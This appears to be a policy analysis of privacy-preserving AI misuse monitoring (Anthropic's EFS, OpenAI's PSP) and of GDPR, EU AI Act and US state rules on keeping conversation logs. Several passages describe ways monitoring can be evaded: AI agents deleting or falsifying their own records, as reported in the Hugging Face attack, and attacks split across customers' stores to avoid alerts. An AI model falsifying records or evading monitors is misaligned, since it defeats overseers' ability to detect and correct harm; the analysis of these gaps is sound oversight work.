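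Reports also differ on how long customers keep the records. Metz reports that customers must keep prompts and responses for 30 days. COINTURK's *Anthropic’ten iki yeni adım*, a less reliable source, gives a maximum of 28 days. The Stack reported in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, which suggests they could keep it for longer. Investigators would need to know whether the figure is a minimum or a maximum.

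EFS covers requests made through Anthropic's Messages API, which sends Claude a prompt and returns its answer. According to Exame, EFS does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions on Anthropic's managed agent service. Those follow their own rules, as they do under ZDR.

In September, Anthropic made customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separate options, so an investigator can't assume that a company "on EFS" has all three.

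| | PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | On the customer's infrastructure or, in a planned version, on OpenAI's | In the customer's Amazon or Google cloud account |
| Who controls the encryption keys | The customer, in the planned version | The customer |
| What reads the text | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's monitoring software, which the cloud company operates on some platforms |
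| Retention period | Not stated | 30 days (Metz) or at most 28 (COINTURK) |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case with transcript IDs but no text |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity | That there is an alert, plus monitoring metadata |
| Review by the provider's staff | Only of content the customer shares, apart from images of possible child abuse | None, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
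| Availability | Tests with early customers in August | Public beta for eligible customers since 23 November |

In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Within two weeks, Anthropic announced a system much closer to OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's thirty-day rule still applies

Some headlines, such as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, gave the impression that Anthropic had abandoned its June rule. Metz's headline calls EFS a "zero data retention option", although her article explains that customers must still keep the data for 30 days. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* is more accurate.

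On 24 November, Anthropic still kept prompts and outputs from its Covered Models for at least 30 days by default. EFS changes who stores them. The only exception to the retention rule is a temporary option that lets eligible customers use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 under zero data retention (ZDR) until they move to EFS. This option does not cover the Mythos models, so the CX Today headline is also wrong about those.

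Customers may also use the temporary option only for their own internal business applications, so a bank could give Fable to its analysts but could not use the option for a public chatbot. Some companies that build products on Claude can extend it to their own eligible business customers if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. ZDR customers who have not been told they are eligible must still turn retention on before using a Covered Model, according to Anthropic's October instructions.

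According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood on 4 November, customers who are eligible for EFS can have zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic with these models for up to 30 days for automated checks. It plans to let them use their own storage and keys.

Until these customers move to EFS, Anthropic has less evidence about them than it did in the summer. If a customer used the option from 1 September to 31 December, normally no text from its Fable requests in those four months would be stored outside its own logs, except anything a classifier flagged. Anthropic would also have no store of those requests to search for patterns. The customers who qualify are probably mostly large, well-known companies that are unlikely to be attackers, but attackers have good reason to steal their passwords and API keys.

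For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full ZDR. AWS also keeps unflagged traffic from Fable customers without ZDR, so an investigator looking for a new kind of harm would find much more in their data.

### A harm that someone recognises 60 days later

Suppose a drug company uses a model to summarise reports of side effects. On 1 December, the model leaves a fatal reaction out of several summaries, and a doctor notices on 30 January, 60 days later. The monitoring software is set up to detect hackers, so the omissions do not trigger an alert.

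If the company used EFS with a 30-day store, the oldest surviving record would be from 31 December, or from 2 January with a 28-day store. The records of the bad summaries would be gone, and Anthropic would have no copy. The company might have copied the encrypted files elsewhere before they expired, but the copies would help only if they could still be decrypted.

Even if the records had survived, it is not clear that Anthropic could search them for the new harm. It has described automated monitoring for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for agents that exceed their users' intentions. The public descriptions do not include a way to order a new search of old records. Such a search might be fairly easy technically, since the software already has permission to read the store and Anthropic could presumably add a check for missing side effects. On Bedrock,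 AWS would probably have to run the new check because it operates the safeguards.

It is also unclear whether the drug company would have to agree to such a search. Anthropic has promised to use the data only for automated safety monitoring. A search for dangerous medical omissions could count as that, but a customer who had agreed to scans for hackers might reasonably object. The customer could stop the search by withdrawing the software's permission, although COINTURK reports that this can also disable the customer's access to Claude.

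With PSP, OpenAI would have at most a list of alert categories and severities, none of them about missing side effects. The customer would have the text only if it had kept it for 60 days, which OpenAI's announcement does not require. In the version with OpenAI's storage, the encrypted text might still be on its servers, but OpenAI's staff could not read it without the customer's help.

The drug company would probably do most of the investigating itself. It has the original reports, so it can compare them with whatever summaries it saved, and it has good reason to find the rest. If it keeps proper records, it may lose little under either system.

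The provider is in a worse position because it needs to know whether the same fault has affected other customers. When Anthropic stores everyone's text, it can suspend deletion as soon as it learns of a problem. If 200 customers store their own, it may have to persuade each of them to stop deleting, and each keeps deleting evidence while its lawyers consider the request.

A new automated check would also produce results that Anthropic could not verify alone. Suppose the check creates 200 Safety Cases, and customers report back on 120 of them and confirm 30. If the other 80 are similar, about 50 of the 200 are real. But customers who find an embarrassing mistake have a reason not to reply, so the true number could be anywhere from 30 to 110. Customers would also have to read a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many omissions the check missed. Anthropic can't use the stored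 data to train a better classifier, so it would need examples from somewhere else.

### When the customer is the suspect

These systems work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen API key, the bank wants to catch the thief, and it can compare the suspicious requests with its own login records and staff schedules. Anthropic would not have those records, so the bank may well be the better investigator.

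A fraudulent company is much harder to investigate. Its security team may be the attacker, and the Safety Case would then alert the team that the software had detected something. The team could report the activity as an authorised test, delete the records or destroy the keys.

The provider can still cut off access. OpenAI can decide on enforcement from the category and severity alone, without the customer's cooperation. COINTURK reports that Anthropic can suspend the service if a customer doesn't respond to an alert within seven days. Cutting off access might prevent another attack, but it would not recover evidence of an earlier one. Ending a customer's zero data retention, which OpenAI can also do, would not recover that evidence either.

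Eligibility checks should keep out some bad customers. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that completing it does not guarantee access. But the checks apply to the organisation, and the person misusing the AI may be one of its employees. An employee who manages the company's cloud storage may be able to delete records even if he can't read them. Customers can log access to the storage, which would help them find out who deleted a record, unless that employee also controls the log.

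An AI agent could also be the suspect. Anthropic intends EFS to catch agents that, for example, exploit a software flaw to get into an internal database. If a company has given such an agent broad permissions in the cloud account that holds the records, the agent might be able to delete them. The company would be wise to keep the records where its agents can't reach them, especially since agents falsified some of their own records during the Hugging Face attack.

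Attacks that involve several customers may also be harder to detect. In support of EFS, Anthropic pointed to an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If an attacker spread such an operation over accounts belonging to five customers, the text would be in five separate stores. Anthropic could compare the customers' alerts, but there might be none if each store held too few requests to look suspicious. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the software can connect records from different customers.

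### Software that can read the data

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* overstates the privacy of EFS when it promises customers "complete privacy", the same as under ZDR. Under EFS, unlike under ZDR, the text is kept for about four weeks after Claude answers, and software that the customer did not write scans it. The customer's encryption keys do not prevent the scanning, because the software must decrypt the records to scan them.

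Whether this matters depends on the customer's concern. If a law firm fears that an Anthropic employee will read its clients' documents, automated review addresses most of that concern. If the firm has promised its clients that no outside system will process their documents after Claude has answered, using EFS breaks that promise. An intruder in the firm's cloud account might also find records that would not have existed under ZDR, but would still have to decrypt them.

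The customer also has to trust that the software does only what the provider has promised. Audit logs can show when the software opened a file, but not necessarily what it searched for or everything it sent back. The provider could also add new categories of alert later. Gogia thinks verification is the difficult part. He considers this kind of system entirely feasible, since security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation.

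Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them. This would address a weakness shared by ZDR and EFS: the provider's systems handle readable text at some point. But any safety monitoring would then have to run inside the same sealed system, where it would be even harder for outsiders to check.

Many customers are satisfied with less than that. Anthropic found that companies in regulated industries generally accepted the need for monitoring but had trouble letting an outside company keep or read the data. Some restrict who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or unreleased financial information, and already have staff cleared to read them. In a statement, Wells Fargo welcomed the arrangement because the bank keeps custody of its logs while Anthropic operates the detection. Apeksha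 Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that privacy-preserving designs could make it easier for banks and hospitals to adopt AI, though each would have to check the details against its own legal duties.

These endorsements are good evidence that the systems solve the customers' privacy problem, but much weaker evidence that they catch misuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) quotes the security chief of Abridge, a health-care AI company, who praises OpenAI for listening to its customers but does not discuss detection. Anthropic says that it consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider systemically important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the consultation covered large, self-selected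 buyers and was not a survey of the market.

The same article warns security teams that they now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank can probably manage this, but a small company may have one person who checks alerts once a week, and its conversations could expire before anyone reads them. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero retention moves the forensic burden without removing it. Gogia also said that PSP is not a forensic record and that OpenAI has not claimed it is. An investigator who needs a complete account of what happened will still depend on the logs that the customer keeps for its own purposes.

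### Availability and independent testing

By late November, eligible customers could use the EFS beta on Anthropic's own platform, directly or through AWS, and on Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay storage and related costs to their cloud providers, which Turow expects to be "immaterial" next to their other cloud bills. Exame notes that the configuration could still change during the beta.

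It is unclear whether PSP has gone beyond its early tests. OpenAI planned to start rolling it out and publish a technical white paper in September, but there is no clear public sign that either happened on time. Metz's November report mentions OpenAI's existing ZDR and its private inference tests but not PSP. OpenAI now offers some business customers encrypted logs without human review. This resembles the planned version of PSP that uses OpenAI's storage, but the two may be separate products.

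The missing white paper matters because OpenAI has explained little else about PSP. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that few details were available about how PSP would work, including how it would handle false positives. The white paper might explain how long customers must keep their text and how the software decrypts it, which would answer several of the questions about the drug company.

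There also appears to be no published independent test of how well either system detects misuse. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS privately before the beta. They are experienced technical companies, but they were also potential customers, and a test of whether a product is practical to use may not measure how many attacks it misses. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* said in September that EFS's detection and false positives would have to be assessed once it was operating at a larger scale.

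A willing customer could test the software without giving anyone access to real conversations. Its security team could simulate attacks split into harmless-looking requests and count how many produced a Safety Case. If the software caught 30 out of 30 varied attacks, it would probably miss fewer than one in ten attacks of the same kinds. Some of the attacks should last longer than the 28 days of requests that the store holds. If an attacker spread 40 requests evenly over 60 days, as in the earlier example, the store would contain only about 19 of them at once, so the test might show whether the software keeps any information about requests it can no longer read.

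## Laws that require deletion and laws that require logs

European companies will soon have legal reasons both to delete conversations and to keep them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to delete personal data they no longer need, while the EU's AI Act will require some of them to keep logs for at least six months. American state laws on the most powerful models mostly require companies to report incidents, which they can often do without keeping the conversations.

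### What the GDPR lets a company keep

Under the GDPR's principle of storage limitation, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The regulation does not set a number of days. Data minimisation limits the amount of data to what those purposes require. The purposes must be "specified, explicit and legitimate". The company must also tell people how long it will keep their data, or at least how it decides.

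People can also ask a company to erase their data. The company must do so if, for example, it no longer needs the data. But it can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or to comply with a legal obligation, or if erasure would seriously impair scientific research or statistics.

If a user complains that a chatbot's advice injured her, the exception for legal claims lets the company keep her conversation for the dispute. It would hardly justify keeping everyone's conversations in case one leads to a lawsuit. The exception for legal obligations covers only those under the law of the EU or a member state, so an American order like the one OpenAI received in 2025 does not automatically qualify.

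The research exception is broader, because the GDPR's preamble counts technological development and privately funded work as research. A study like Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude's conversations could plausibly qualify. But the company must add safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and must use data that identifies nobody if the research can be done that way. The exception therefore suits counting harms better than finding the people who were harmed.

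### Keeping conversations for a harm nobody knows about yet

A company probably can't keep everyone's chats just because a future safety investigation might need them. That purpose has no natural end, so nobody could say when the company had stopped needing the data.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault and left it there until an ethical hacker got in more than a year later. The court accepted that a company may reuse customer data to find and fix errors, if that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, but it may not keep the copy for longer than the testing and repairs require. By the same reasoning, an AI company could keep conversations while it investigates a known fault, but would find it harder to justify keeping them for faults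 it has not yet discovered.

A company would have a better case for keeping conversations if it defined the purpose and the period in advance. For example, it could keep a random 1% of conversations for 180 days to measure harmful behaviour by its model, and let only a small team search them. To justify the 180 days, it could point to how long companies took to discover some of the agent incidents of 2026. A regulator might reply that a smaller sample would be enough, or that the company could run automated checks in the first week and then delete the text. The company would probably rely on its "legitimate interest" in safety, which it must weigh against its users' interests, so the result is hard to predict.

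Health information is a more serious obstacle. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about people's health, religion and sex lives, among other things. To keep such data, a company needs not only a legitimate interest but also a ground such as explicit consent, a legal claim or research that EU or national law provides for. A conversation about suicidal thoughts very likely counts as health data, so the chats that would matter most in a case like Adam Raine's are among the hardest to justify keeping in advance.

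### Six months of logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for uses listed in its Annex III. Those uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

No company has to keep these logs yet. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but that July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launches a hiring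 tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to keep logs.

The Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it professionally. The provider of a hiring tool is usually the software firm that built it, even if the tool runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of the deployer, in both cases only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

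The scope of that last exception is unclear. If the GDPR's general duty to minimise data could shorten the period, the six-month minimum would have little effect. The exception more naturally covers a specific national rule that requires certain data to be deleted sooner.

Six months is much longer than the usual 30 days, but much shorter than the ten years for which the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation. In the third year, an investigator might therefore learn how a company had tested its system but not what outputs users had received.

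### Whether a log must contain the conversation

Article 12 requires the log to record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but it does not mention conversation text. It sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as a police system that matches faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

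A company could argue from this list that logs need not include conversation text. Legislators explicitly required input data when they wanted it logged, and even then only the inputs that produced a match. The principle of data minimisation supports this reading.

Engineers tend to read the article more broadly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an unofficial guide, recommends logging each use of the model so that developers can identify the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a research paper, reports that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions. It argues that even these are insufficient because many failures come from how people and software share the work, for example when everyone assumes that oversight is happening but nobody is doing it.

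The broader reading is more convincing for language models. For a credit model that turns ten numbers into a score, a log of the numbers and the score may be all anyone needs. But if a language model's mistake is in its wording, a log that records only the time of each answer doesn't help identify the risk. A language model's logs probably need to include at least some text, though a regulator or court may disagree.

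What the AI Act requires companies to log also affects people's right to erasure. A company can refuse to erase data the Act requires it to log, but it can't use the Act to justify keeping anything more. If the Act requires only times and scores, the company needs another reason to keep the text of conversations.

### Ordinary chatbots and the models behind them

Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT or Claude generally fall outside these duties, because general conversation is not on the high-risk list. The logging rules would not have covered Raine's chats. A business that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants could bring it under these rules, and could itself become the provider of a high-risk system. What counts as high-risk may still change, because the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

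The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", must track, document and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice adds a deadline of two to fifteen days for the first report, depending on the harm, and the five-year rule for incident documentation described earlier. Neither the Act nor the code requires these developers to keep ordinary conversations.

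The July 2026 amendments gave European regulators a new way to stop deletion. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can order a company to retain all the data the Office considers necessary to check compliance with the Act. This power covers most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, so it should reach ChatGPT and Claude even when they are not high-risk. The amendments postponed the high-risk chapter but not this power, so it appears to be available already.

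Like a legal hold, such an order can preserve only what still exists when it arrives. The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, but the logs may lawfully be deleted after six months. If it opens a case in the second year, it may find very few logs left.

### Reporting an incident without the evidence

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities within two to fifteen days, according to the law firm Jones Walker. *Article 73* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a start date of 2 August 2026 for this duty. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little practical effect before then.

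After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes. This requirement preserves the state of the system, but it can't restore a conversation that the provider deleted a month earlier.

The American laws require no more than this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so a developer could write it from a newspaper article without consulting any conversation logs.

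Few of the cases described earlier would qualify. The law mainly covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control over a model, if it kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that falsified commands during the Hugging Face attack might fit the last category. Raine's suicide and the Tumbler Ridge shooting do not obviously fit any category.

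SB 315 does require large developers to keep some records. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year and keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. They must also keep any information they redact from published documents for five years. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary to check compliance, but the law does not require developers to keep any conversations for the audit.

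Like the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act appear to impose no duty to store users' conversations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking the other two and adding the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the duties largely common to the three laws as publishing a safety framework, issuing transparency reports, reporting incidents and registering with the state. It does not list storing conversations.

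A developer that must report incidents but need not keep evidence can benefit from not discovering them. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, and a developer that deletes its logs quickly is less likely to learn that much. Illinois also lets members of the public report incidents, but they would rarely know about an agent that broke into a system unnoticed.

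Companies could close part of this gap themselves. In Illinois, a large developer's safety framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its own framework. If a developer committed in its framework to keeping certain logs for 180 days, the auditor could check whether it did, and the attorney general could enforce the commitment. The law doesn't require this commitment, and a developer could later remove it by publishing the change with a justification.

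### A hiring tool that runs under zero retention

Suppose that in February 2028 a software firm launches a hiring tool that sends job applications to a language model under a ZDR contract. The model returns a score and a short explanation. A supermarket chain uses the tool, and on 3 April the model marks an applicant down for a career gap caused by maternity leave.

The model's developer normally has no text, and the AI Act does not require it to keep any, because it is not the provider of the hiring tool. The software firm and the supermarket must each keep any of the tool's own logs that they control. The ZDR contract does not excuse them, since it limits only what the model's developer stores. The firm can save each prompt before sending it and each answer when it arrives.

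| Record | Who has it | Minimum period under the AI Act | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model developer's copy of the prompt and answer | Normally nobody | None | Nothing |
| The firm's account and usage data | The model's developer | None | That the firm was using the model that day |
| The hiring tool's log | The firm, the supermarket or both | Six months | The time and score, and the model's explanation if the log includes text |
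| Technical documentation | The firm | Ten years | How the firm tested the tool, and its known limits |
| Records of human oversight | The supermarket | None stated in Article 26 | Whether anybody checked the score |
| The application and the decision | The supermarket | None | What the applicant wrote and what happened to her |

The firm needs to plan for this before it signs the contract. The amended Act requires the firm to have a written agreement with the model's supplier covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The firm should make sure it can record which model version gave each answer, because otherwise nobody may be able to trace the fault to a particular release. If the supplier does not pass on the model's full reasoning, the firm can't log it, and under ZDR the reasoning is normally lost. Customer-held storage like Anthropic's could not serve as the log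 because its retention period of about 30 days is too short.

The supermarket also needs to keep its own evidence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove human oversight. A regulator would want to know who reviewed the scores, whether that person could overrule them, and what happened when the tool behaved strangely.

If the applicant complains in September, the log from April must still exist, unless an exception applies. The national authority can demand the log from the firm, and the supermarket must cooperate. A public body that enforces equality law can also request the log through that authority. The applicant can ask for a copy of her data under the GDPR.

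How much they learn depends on what the firm chose to log. If the log has only scores and times, the regulator could combine it with the supermarket's applications and test whether women with career gaps scored lower than similar men. That might be enough to show discrimination across hundreds of applicants, but it would not show why this woman got her score. If the log includes the explanation, the regulator might find the maternity leave mentioned in it. The firm could also run her application through the model again if the same version were still available, but the model might give a different answer.

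If she complains in November, the firm and the supermarket may already have lawfully deleted the April log. The supermarket might still have her application and its decision, and the firm would have its technical documentation. If the fault is still affecting other applicants, the regulator could look for it in more recent logs. If the firm fixed the fault in April without realising what it had done, there might be no later cases to find.
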